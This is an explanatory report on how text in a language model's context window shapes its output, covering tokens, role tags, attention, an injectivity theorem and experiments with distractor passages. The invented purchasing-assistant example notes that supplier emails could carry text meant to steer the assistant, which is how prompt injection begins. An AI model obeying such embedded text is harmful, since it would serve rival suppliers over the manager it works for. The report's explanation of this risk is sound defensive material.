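# How everything in a language model's context window can influence its output, and what that means for untrusted input

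## What is a context window, and what ends up in it?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Applications such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce whole conversations by repeating that operation. The context window is the text that the model can take into account when it computes the next word. People also use the term for the maximum length of that text, as when a company advertises a window of a million tokens. *Context windows*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, compares the window to a working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text on which the company trained the model.

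Much of what is in the context window comes from sources other than the user. It includes the application developer's instructions, the model's own earlier replies, and, if the assistant can use the web or an inbox, pages and messages that strangers wrote. The model computes its next word from all of this together.

### Tokens and the generation loop

Language models work in tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole short word such as "cat", while a long word splits into several tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* estimates that a token in the Gemini models is about four characters long, and that 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. A model's vocabulary is the set of all the tokens it can use.

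A language model's basic operation is to compute P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), the probability of each candidate token for position i given every token before it (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). In the textbook's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The software then samples, picking one token at random according to these probabilities. If it picks "all", it appends "all" to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the reply.

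Each token the model generates becomes part of its input for the next one. If the first token drawn had been "the", every later step would have started from a different text.

Only the contents of the context window change from one step to the next. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define its behaviour, and as Jurafsky and Martin point out, a prompt does not change them. Text in the window can still have very large effects. Google Cloud's *Long context* describes giving Gemini 1.5, an older model, a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Google reports that with this material in its window, the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. The model has this ability only while the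 material is in its window.

### The model keeps nothing between calls

The model retains nothing from an exchange once its reply is complete. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic tells developers that they must always send the full history of a conversation. The application stores the transcript, adds the user's new message at the end and sends everything again. A chatbot seems to remember an earlier remark because the application sends it that remark again with each new message.

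OpenAI can also store the history on its servers, so a developer can send a reference to the previous response instead of resending the history. The model still processes the earlier text, and OpenAI bills all of it as input on every turn.

Because the model is stateless, it has no record of its own to check the transcript against. OpenAI shows developers how to write a past conversation by hand, using a knock-knock joke as the example. The developer types both the user's lines and the assistant's "Who's there?", and the model continues from a reply it never gave.

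### What fills the window, and how role tags join it up

Anthropic counts everything in a request towards the context window: the system prompt (the developer's instructions, which come first), the descriptions of the tools the model may call, every message so far, and any images, documents and tool results. The reply counts too, as the model produces it.

The user's own words are often a tiny part of the context window. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, using illustrative token counts. (An agent is a model that an application lets call tools repeatedly to carry out a task.) About 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything, including the system prompt, notes from earlier sessions and the project's conventions. The user's request to fix a login bug takes 45 tokens. Claude Code then opens four files, which add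 another 6,900 tokens, and the user's screen shows only a brief notice for each.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning takes up space in the window while the model produces it, but companies differ on whether it stays there for later turns. Anthropic keeps it by default on newer models and strips it on older ones. For gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run, OpenAI advises developers to keep the reasoning while the model is still calling tools, because the model needs it to continue, and to drop it after the final answer.

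All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens. The only boundaries in the sequence are role tags, special tokens that mark where a stretch of text begins and ends and which role it belongs to. In OpenAI's format for gpt-oss, for example, each message consists of a start marker, a header that names the role, a marker for the beginning of the content, the content itself and an end marker. There are five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. (OpenAI reserves "system" here for settings such as the date, and puts what most people call the system prompt under "developer".) Reasoning is formatted as an assistant message with an extra label.

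In OpenAI's worked example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model's input contains, in order, the settings, the developer's instructions, the user's question, a line of the model's reasoning, its call to a weather tool, and the tool's output, which gives sunshine and 20 degrees. The input ends with a start marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there.

OpenAI also ranks the roles for cases where instructions conflict, with system text at the top and tool output at the bottom. Whether models reliably follow the role tags has to be tested by experiment. Even a tag that models always followed would carry limited information, because it records how text arrived rather than who wrote it. OpenAI (2024) specified that the application always sets the role, and described the user role as covering end users' input or "a catch-all for data we want to provide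 to the model". If a user pastes a colleague's letter into the chat, the letter arrives under the user's role.

### An example: three suppliers

Suppose a company needs 200 desks. Its purchasing manager uses an assistant that can search, open and send email, and asks it to compare the quotes in the inbox and recommend one. Supplier A quotes 46,000 euros with delivery in four weeks, Supplier B quotes 43,500 with delivery in six, and Supplier C quotes 49,000 with delivery in two. The table shows what is in the context window when the assistant begins its answer. The company and the token counts are invented.

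| Part of the window | Role | Who wrote it | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | System | The assistant's developer | 1,200 |
| Descriptions of the email tools | System | The assistant's developer | 800 |
| Request to compare the quotes | User | The purchasing manager | 60 |
| Reasoning, and a call to search the inbox | Reasoning, assistant | The model | 190 |
| Search results | Tool | The mail program; the suppliers wrote the subject lines | 200 |
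| Calls to open three emails | Assistant | The model | 90 |
| Email from Supplier A | Tool | Supplier A's sales staff | 700 |
| Email from Supplier B | Tool | Supplier B's sales staff | 900 |
| Email from Supplier C, with price list | Tool | Supplier C's sales staff | 2,600 |
| Total | | | 6,740 |

The application has called the model three times so far. The first call sent 2,060 tokens (the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the request), and the model responded with the search. The second sent those tokens again with the search and its results, 2,450 in all. The third sent the full 6,740. If the answer takes 360 tokens and the manager adds a 20-token follow-up question, the next call will send 7,120 tokens, or slightly fewer if the application drops the old reasoning.

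Only the developer and the manager have authority to direct the assistant, and the manager's request makes up less than one per cent of the window. The three emails make up 62 per cent, and they are untrusted text. The suppliers who wrote them may give the assistant information about desks and prices but have no right to tell it what to do. The suppliers are also rivals who each stand to make money from the recommendation, yet all three emails carry the same role, because the tag identifies only the tool that fetched them. Any of the emails could include text meant to steer the assistant, which is how prompt injection attacks begin.

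### How much fits, and what stays outside

The supplier window is very small by late 2026 standards. Anthropic gives its recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, a window of one million tokens, and its other models 200,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had 128,000. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview* lists 1,048,576 input tokens for that older model, and AI Toolbox, a third-party site, reports the same window for the Gemini 4 models, including the one Google released on 18 November 2026. By Google's ratio of words to tokens, a million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 English words.

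A chat application may offer a much smaller context window than the model behind it supports. According to AI Toolbox, people who use the Gemini app without a paid plan get 32,000 tokens. Android Authority, a technology news site, has criticised Google for not making the difference clearer.

Knowledge from training is stored in the model's weights, outside the context window. The assistant can explain what a payment term means without any document, but it can report this month's price of a desk only if the price is in the window. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff.

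Files and messages that the agent has not opened are also outside the window. The manager's inbox might contain a complaint from last year about Supplier B's late deliveries, but it has no effect on the recommendation unless a search returns it. In Claude Code, the window holds a one-line description of each skill (Anthropic's term for a set of instructions for a particular job), and the full text enters only when the agent uses that skill. The agent can also hand research to a second instance of the model with a separate window. In the simulation, this second instance reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token summary.

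Text can also leave the window. When the input is too long, chat applications may silently drop the oldest messages, whereas Anthropic's API rejects the request. Agents on long tasks more often rely on compaction, which replaces older parts of the window with a summary to free space. In the Claude Code simulation, the summary is 12 per cent as long as the conversation it replaces. It keeps the user's requests, the errors and their fixes, and the pending tasks, but omits full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. Claude Code also reloads the system prompt and project instructions.

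Removing a text from the context window does not necessarily remove what it contributed. Suppose Supplier C's email overstates its stock, and the summary that replaces the email repeats the claim. The claim is then still in the window, but in the model's words and perhaps without Supplier C's name. The notes that Claude Code saves for future sessions can also carry text into a conversation the next day.

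### What it means for text to influence an answer

In the rest of this report, the influence of a piece of text in the context window means the change in the probabilities of the model's possible outputs when someone adds, removes or alters that text. In the example of the three suppliers, the model might recommend A with probability 0.30, B with 0.50 and C with 0.20 when the emails are unchanged. If someone deleted one sentence about a ten-year guarantee from Supplier C's email, the probability for C might fall to 0.12 while the other two rise. That change is the sentence's influence on the recommendation, regardless of which supplier the model recommends on a given run.

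Because the software samples, a single answer is poor evidence of whether a sentence influenced the output. The model may recommend B with or without the sentence, even though the sentence changed the probabilities. It may also give different recommendations from identical windows. Measuring influence requires comparing the probabilities, or comparing many runs with the text to many without it.

Any token in the context window can influence the output, through a mechanism in the model's architecture called attention. How much a particular passage influences a particular answer has to be measured, and the effect may be negligible. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and had four models answer with the full history or with reduced versions of it. Another model, GPT-5, judged the answers. Replacing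 each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave answers at least as good as those produced with the full history. About 36 per cent of users' later messages needed no history, but deleting the history for every message made the answers substantially worse.

These results concern the quality of the answers, which can stay the same while the text changes. When summaries replaced the full replies, the models' median response was about a quarter shorter. The old replies had therefore been influencing at least the length of the output, even where GPT-5 detected no loss in quality without them.

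## Why can any token in the window change what comes next?

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer converts each token in the context window into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that each revise them. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Researchers call the vector at a particular position and layer a hidden state. After the last layer, the model computes the probability of each possible next token from the hidden state at the final position only. Earlier text can affect the next token only if information about it reaches that position, and attention is the operation that moves it there.

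### One attention step

Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from other positions to each position, and a small network then processes each position separately.

In the attention step, the model multiplies each token's hidden state by three learned matrices to produce three vectors, called the query, key and value. The query represents the information that would be useful at that token's position, the key represents the kind of information the token has, and the value is the information it passes on. These descriptions are loose, because training sets the matrices and nobody assigns them a meaning.

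To update the final position, the model compares that position's query q with the key kⱼ of every token j. It takes the dot product, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and scales it to get a score:

sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √dₖ

Here dₖ is the length of the key vectors. Without the scaling, long vectors would produce very large scores, which make training harder. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

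aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Finally, the model multiplies each token's value by its weight, sums the results and adds the sum to the hidden state at the final position. It does the same for every other position, but each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. This design comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, which gives a single formula for all positions at once: Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ)V. The matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token.

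Suppose the purchasing assistant from the earlier example has written "The cheapest quote is", and only three tokens are visible. The token for Supplier B's price scores 3, the token for Supplier A's price scores 1, and a word from an email signature scores −1. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 0.4, so softmax gives them weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Softmax amplifies differences between scores because it is exponential, as *A Practical Survey on Faster and Lighter Transformers* (2021) also points out. Here, each 2-point gap makes one weight about 7.4 times the next.

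The signature still receives some weight. Softmax uses exponentials, which are always above zero, so it cannot give a visible token a weight of exactly zero, although a computer may round an extremely small weight down to zero. Each token's weighted value is added to the update, and because the weights add up to 1, its weight leaves less for the other tokens. The calculation has no separate term for who wrote a token, and it treats role tags as ordinary tokens.

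Each layer performs this calculation several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with different matrices. A token that receives almost no weight in one head may receive a lot in another.

### How much attention one relevant token keeps

Suppose one token holds the information that the model needs. Its share of the attention, a∗, depends on its own score s∗ and on the scores of all the other visible tokens. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes it as:

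a∗ = exp(s∗) / (exp(s∗) + the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all other tokens j)

Suppose the relevant token scores 5 and a thousand neutral tokens score −4 each. The relevant token contributes exp(5), about 148.4. Each neutral token contributes exp(−4), about 0.018, so together they contribute about 18.3. The relevant token's share is 148.4 / 166.7, or about 0.89.

A rival statement gives a different answer to the same question, such as a price from an outdated quote. If we add one token from a rival statement and it also scores 5, the denominator rises to 315.1 and the relevant token's share falls to 0.47. It would take about 8,100 more neutral tokens to reduce the share by the same amount.

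| Other tokens in the window | Relevant token's share a∗ |
|---|---|
| 1,000 neutral | 0.89 |
| 2,000 neutral | 0.80 |
| 1,000 neutral and 1 rival | 0.47 |
| 1,000 neutral and 5 rivals | 0.16 |

These scores are invented, but Liu measured the share in five small open models and found that it predicted their errors in looking up a fact far better than context length did. The formula covers one head at one position. A token's total influence also depends on its value and on the other layers.

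### Influence through other positions

A token can influence the output even if the final position gives it almost no attention. After the first layer, the hidden state at each position contains information from earlier positions, and the second layer reads these mixed states.

Suppose Supplier C's email opens with "All prices exclude delivery" and gives a price of 49,000 euros further down. In the first layer, the position of "49,000" attends to the word "exclude" with a weight of 0.5. In the second layer, the final position attends to "49,000" with a weight of 0.6. Multiplying the two weights gives this path a strength of 0.3. If the final position attends directly to "exclude" with a weight of only 0.01, nearly all of that word's influence on the final position comes through the price.

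In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this. If the starting vector of one token changes slightly, the final hidden state moves by at most a constant times a sum over all the paths from that token to the final position, with each path weighted by the product of the attention weights along it. A path may stay at one position from one layer to the next, because each layer adds to the existing hidden state instead of replacing it.

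The number of paths from an earlier token to the final position grows quickly with the number of layers. A token 100 positions before the end has one path through a single layer, 101 through two and 5,151 through three. The final token has only one path, however many layers there are. Barbero and colleagues conclude that there are more opportunities to preserve information from tokens near the start of a prompt. Their result is an upper limit, so it does not show that any particular token has a large effect.

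To simplify the mathematics, they also treated the attention weights as fixed. In a real model, the weights depend on the text, which gives tokens another way to influence the output. A change to the hidden state at one position changes that position's query and key in the next layer, which affects how much attention other tokens receive. For example, if the manager's request includes the words "delivery within four weeks", the model may give more weight to delivery times in emails that appear thousands of tokens later.

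### A proof that different prompts leave different states

Attention gives every visible token a path to the final position. That alone doesn't rule out two different prompts producing exactly the same final state, for example because their effects cancel out, in which case the model would treat them identically. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under certain assumptions, this almost never happens. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

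Their theorem concerns a transformer with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Let r(s; θ) be the hidden state at the final position after the last layer, where s is the prompt and θ stands for all the model's weights. Then, with probability 1, for every pair of prompts:

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

The probability is over the random weights a model has when training starts. The theorem requires these weights to come from a distribution with a density, such as the normal distribution, so that no exact value has a positive probability. Training must use gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights little by little to reduce errors, for a finite number of steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component of the model must also be real-analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near any point. The exponential in softmax is real-analytic, and so are the activation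 functions (the curved functions inside the small network in each layer) of all 18 model families that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

The proof uses the squared distance between the final states of two different prompts, as a function of the weights. This distance is a combination of real-analytic functions, so it is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Finding one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different final states rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in the last token, one can choose weights that make the final state depend only on that token and its position. If they differ earlier, one can set an attention head so that the final position attends almost entirely to the first token where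 they differ.

The set of weights that make these two prompts collide therefore has zero volume, so weights drawn at random from a distribution with a density have probability zero of landing in it. Because there are finitely many possible prompts, and so finitely many pairs, the collision sets for all pairs together also have zero volume.

The remaining step is to show that training cannot move the weights onto a collision set. One step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but Nikolaou and colleagues show that, except on a set of measure zero, it cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. The weights therefore still have a density after any finite number of steps, whichever training examples developers choose for each step.

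The theorem does not show how far apart the states are, so the team also looked for collisions in existing models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, and compared the states for about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of six language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They counted two states as colliding if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance in the final layer was 0.62. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. By their count, this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again they found no collisions. These tests cover only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Single-token prompts alone make over 34 billion pairs in Gemma 3-1B, one of Google's small open models.

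Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from hidden states. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so their algorithm starts at the first position, tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state, and then moves to the next. With GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, it reconstructed all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens without error, averaging about 28 seconds each. The algorithm needs the states at every position in a layer. Recovering the prompt from the final state alone is possible in principle, but the team left an efficient method to future work.

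### A different state can give the same word

Different hidden states can produce the same next token. Nikolaou and colleagues placed 10,000 different Wikipedia passages, each 50 tokens long, before the unfinished sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token was "dog" every time, although the final hidden states were all clearly different.

Suppose the assistant is about to name either Supplier A or Supplier B, and gives B a probability of 0.62. Someone adds a sentence to one of the emails in its context window, and the probability of B falls to 0.60. If the software always picks the most probable token, it picks B both times. If it samples, it can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and choose B when the number is below B's probability. With the same random number, the added sentence changes the answer only when the number falls between 0.60 and 0.62, which happens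 2 per cent of the time. If B had started at 0.51, the same drop would have made A the more probable answer.

Small changes matter more in longer answers. If the added text has a 1 per cent chance of changing which token is drawn at each step, a 300-token answer has about a 95 per cent chance of diverging somewhere.

The effect can also be too small to matter in practice. Barbero and colleagues proved that the final states of some pairs of different prompts become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. Their example is a sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated once more. In Gemma 7B, another open Google model, strings of about 50 repeated digits brought the difference close to the smallest the number format could represent. The difference shrank more slowly with varied digits. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

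This agrees with the injectivity theorem, which requires the distance to be above zero but sets no minimum. When the distance is very small, the model can give a wrong answer. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones followed by a single zero, and at about 300 digits it began to answer "one". But long runs of identical tokens are unusual. Nikolaou and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3-1B, the smallest distance between the states of ordinary texts rose with length at first and then levelled off. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the closest pairs they inspected were mostly pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

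### Where the theorem's assumptions fail

The theorem does not cover a model in which two tokens have the same starting vector. Swapping one of these tokens for the other would not change the calculation, so both prompts would give the same result. Random starting weights have probability zero of producing identical vectors, so someone would have to create them deliberately.

Ordinary training departs from the theorem's assumptions in other ways. The theorem treats weights as exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. Developers also often clip gradients, which means shrinking updates that are too large. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to every layer of the model and notes that the proof doesn't cover clipping or low-precision updates. Whether injectivity survives them is an open theoretical problem, so the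 collision tests on finished models matter more.

Quantisation, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory and time, can create collisions, where different prompts have identical hidden states. Von Strauss ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts, saved the hidden states and rounded them. Rounding to 8 bits per number produced no collisions. Rounding to 4 bits, with steps 17 times as coarse, produced 1,713 colliding pairs of prompts, concentrated in the deeper layers.

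If δ is the size of a rounding step, rounding moves each number in a state by at most δ/2, so it moves a state of d numbers by at most √d · δ/2. Two states therefore cannot merge if they are more than √d · δ apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, √d is 64, so this distance is 64 rounding steps. The rounding in this experiment was coarser than necessary because von Strauss used a single scale for each layer, set by the largest value in that layer.

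Rounding a model's weights has a different effect from rounding its hidden states. It produces a slightly different model, which can still compute its hidden states in finer steps. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in tests of several models with weights rounded to 4 bits, including one with 70 billion parameters.

### Text that attention cannot reach

Some text in a conversation has no direct effect on the next token. The clearest case is text that the application has dropped or replaced with a summary, because the model never receives it.

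An application can also leave text in place but mask it, which sets each masked token's score to minus infinity and its weight to exactly zero. The masked text's positions may still matter. Liu hid neutral filler text from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but still counted its positions, which left a long gap between the relevant fact and the question. At 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy was between 0.48 and 0.54, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 when the filler was visible. Liu attributes the drop to the gap, because models do not encounter gaps like this in training. The effect was much weaker in a smaller model from the same family.

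Some models use sliding-window attention, in which each position attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. This saves computation, but information can still travel further than one window by passing through intermediate positions. If each position attends to itself and the 4,095 tokens before it, two layers can carry information across 8,190 positions and 32 layers across about 131,000. A token beyond that distance has no path to the final position, but it may still have an effect if the model used it while writing an earlier part of its reply, because that part is now in the window. Some models combine sliding-window layers with layers that attend to everything, which keeps the whole context window within reach.

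Cached text influences the output just as newly processed text does. When an application resends the same opening text, such as the system prompt and tool descriptions in the supplier example, a provider can store that text's keys and values and reuse them. Adding text at the end doesn't change these vectors, because they don't depend on later tokens. The new tokens' queries score the stored keys exactly as if the model had just computed them. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores such internal states is in effect storing the user's text and should protect it accordingly. The cache is useful only while the opening text stays the same. If the developer changes the first word of the system prompt, the model has to process the whole window again, because the hidden state at every later position depends on that word.

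## How much does text that should not matter change the answer?

Researchers measure a passage's influence by running the model with and without it and comparing either accuracy (the share of questions the model answers correctly) or the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it requires questions with known answers, and it misses any change that doesn't make a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

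### Measuring the change in probabilities

Let P(a) be the probability of answer a when the passage is in the window, and Q(a) its probability when the passage is absent. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence combines the changes in all the answers into one number:

D(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) · ln(P(a) / Q(a))

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) gives each piece of context a "persuasion score" for how much it changes a model's answer. The score is measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, and is zero if the context changes nothing. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) averages this score over many contexts to estimate how easily the answer to a particular question changes.

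In the earlier example, the purchasing assistant recommends Suppliers A, B and C with probabilities 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. Suppose the probabilities are 0.33, 0.55 and 0.12 without the guarantee sentence in Supplier C's email. The sentence's influence is 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.33) + 0.50 · ln(0.50/0.55) + 0.20 · ln(0.20/0.12), or about 0.026 nats. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.023.

KL divergence can also become infinite. If deleting Supplier C's whole email reduced the probability of C to zero, the formula would divide by zero. *IHDec* (2026), which measures the influence of a whole role by removing its text, therefore uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares P and Q with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

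J(P, Q) = ½ · D(P‖M) + ½ · D(Q‖M)

It is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693. In the supplier example, it is 0.006 for deleting the guarantee sentence and 0.075 for deleting the email.

### Tracing an answer to parts of the window

Context attribution methods score each part of the window by how much it contributed to a particular answer. The simplest method removes one part at a time, which takes one extra run per part. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates this with less computation. Removing one part at a time can also miss duplicated information. If two emails give the same price, deleting either one may leave the answer unchanged, even though the assistant needs at least one of them.

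*ContextCite* (2024) instead removes many random combinations of parts and fits a simple model that predicts how each removal changes the probability of the original answer. It tests the resulting scores by deleting the top-scoring parts to see how far the answer's probability falls, and by checking whether the scores predict the effect of new random deletions.

Users can treat the top-scoring passages as citations when they check an answer based on a long document. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also uses attribution to find the steps in the model's own reasoning that led to its conclusion. But an attribution score doesn't show whether a passage should have influenced the answer. Experimenters study that by adding text that should make no difference.

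### Neutral filler and rival statements

In 2023, Shi and colleagues reported that one irrelevant sentence could make a model reason worse. The same year, Nelson F. Liu (not the Liu cited earlier) and colleagues found that models used information better at the start and end of a long context than in the middle. In 2025, Hong, Troynikov and Huber of Chroma, a database company, measured a decline in accuracy as inputs grew in 18 leading models, and called it "context rot".

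Liu (2026) points out that the studies of long contexts changed length and content together, so their results could not show which one was responsible. Liu's experiment keeps the context length and the position of the relevant statement fixed and changes only the surrounding text. Each context contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random depth and ends by asking for that code. The surrounding text is either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing statements that give codes for nouns drawn at random from a list of 51. Some of the competing statements are rivals, which give a different code for the river.

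With up to 4,000 tokens of neutral filler (32,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B), four of the five models kept an accuracy of about 0.97 to 1.00. The fifth, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 0.91 at 2,048 tokens. With 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of competing statements, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21. At 32,000 tokens, the competing statements typically made the correct code about 117 times less probable than it was with no surrounding text (4.76 nats). Random numbers of the same length reduced its probability by less than 1 per cent.

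The rival statements caused nearly all of this damage. In Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, the average loss was 0.03 nats with no rivals, 1.37 with one and 3.45 with six or more. Extra statements about other nouns explained at most 0.3 per cent of the variation in loss.

Liu also measured how much attention each model gave the relevant statement, using the eight attention heads that attended to it most in the short context. Across 126,473 trials, this attention share explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variance in loss, depending on the model, while context length explained 2 to 8 per cent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

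These results come from one artificial task and from models with at most 3 billion parameters. Liu did not change the attention directly to see whether accuracy would change too, so the evidence shows that attention predicts accuracy, but not that it causes it. Liu also couldn't measure the effect of non-rival competitors in long contexts, because every competing context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival.

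Accuracy in contexts with at least one rival statement was between 0.25 and 0.52, and part of that loss comes from the task itself. When the context gives two codes for the river, nothing marks either as the true one, so a careful human reader could only guess. The experiment is strong evidence that rival statements influence the output, but weaker evidence that models read badly.

### How much related text it takes

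In *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), Gao, Chen and Huang took questions with definite answers from four public datasets. They placed the passage containing the answer among distractors and filled the context to a fixed length of up to 128,000 tokens. The "hard" distractors were Wikipedia passages on the same topic that did not contain the answer. The rest of the filler was either a repeated sentence about grass and sky or random Wikipedia passages. They varied the proportion of hard distractors and used 200 questions for each setting.

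The table gives the percentage of correct answers on one dataset, Natural Questions, with the repeated sentence as filler.

| Model | 4,000 tokens, filler only | 128,000 tokens, filler only | 128,000 tokens, 10% hard | 128,000 tokens, all hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.0 | 55.5 | 29.0 | 23.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 87.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5 | 68.0 | 45.5 | 32.5 |

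Replacing the first 10 per cent of the filler with hard distractors caused more than half of the total drop in score in all three models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the score by 14.5 points, and replacing the other 90 per cent lowered it by another 10.5.

Gao and colleagues explain this with the attention formula. In the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that retrieve information, hard distractors scored on average 5.83 higher than the repeated sentence. Because softmax is exponential, each hard token counts about 340 times as much as a filler token in the competition for attention. At a proportion of 10 per cent, hard distractors therefore already make up about 97 per cent of that competition, and adding more changes little. The team also tried sharpening the softmax, which should favour the relevant passage, but accuracy fell. They suggest the model had learned to work with the original setting.

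This pattern affects how much an application gains by filtering its search results. If the assistant retrieves ten outdated quotes for the same desks and a filter removes eight, the remaining two may still cause much of the error that all ten would have caused.

In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit from reducing competition. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and placing them in the window before the model answers.) They gave two small models 20 short passages, one of which contained the answer. Phi-2 gave exactly the expected answer to 52.5 per cent of questions when it had only the right passage, and to 24.5 per cent when 19 closely related passages were added. Replacing 15 of those 19 with less related passages of the same length raised the score only to 30.5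 per cent.

Four closely related passages remained, and by Gao and colleagues' account these could still have caused most of the loss. The greater length and larger number of passages could also explain part of it. With passages of 80 words instead of 50, the other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did not recover at all on the exact-answer measure.

### Does length do harm by itself?

Neutral filler sometimes reduced accuracy. In the table, lengthening the context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens with filler alone lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 16.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 2 points, too few to distinguish from chance with 200 questions. But on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the same change reduced Llama's accuracy from 86.5 to 70.0 per cent.

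Gao and colleagues also shortened contexts of 131,000 tokens in two ways. One started with 80 per cent hard distractors and removed them step by step. The other started with 20 per cent hard distractors and removed only the random Wikipedia passages, keeping all of the roughly 26,000 tokens of hard distractors. Accuracy rose by about the same amount with both methods until the context was down to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard distractors raised accuracy more only below that length, when almost none were left.

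Removing unrelated passages helped much more than it should have if competition from related passages were the whole explanation. Reduced competition may account for part of the gain, because random Wikipedia passages are real prose and probably draw more attention than a repeated sentence about grass. The figure of 340 applies only to the repeated sentence.

Du and colleagues (2025) masked filler tokens from the model but still counted their positions. Accuracy fell, and they concluded that length alone does harm. Liu reproduced the drop on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, where 30,000 masked tokens lowered two models' accuracy by 11 to 18 points. In the code task described earlier, masked filler also hurt Qwen2.5-1.5B but visible filler did not, so the gap in positions may cause the harm.

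Liu's own tests on MMLU do not rule out a length effect on reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1 per cent of the questions correctly without filler, 57.5 per cent with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text, and only 36.0 per cent with 4,096 tokens of blank space. Liu did not test longer visible filler on MMLU.

Competition from related passages therefore explains most of the loss when a small model has to look up one fact. Length lowers performance further, by an amount that depends on the model and the task, and its effect seems larger when the model has to combine several facts. Competition and length are hard to separate in ordinary use, because a longer context usually contains more related passages. The position of the relevant text does not explain these results, since all three teams placed it at random.

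### More realistic tasks, and what training changes

In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), Lee, Jo and colleagues added distractors to 11 existing tests of answering questions from documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading Google model of 2025, scored 77.8 on average without distractors. Adding random documents reduced that score by 9.0 per cent, an unrelated chat history by 19.6 per cent, and hard distractors, written by another model to resemble each question, by 38.3 per cent. The largest fall was 80.6 per cent, in a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters.

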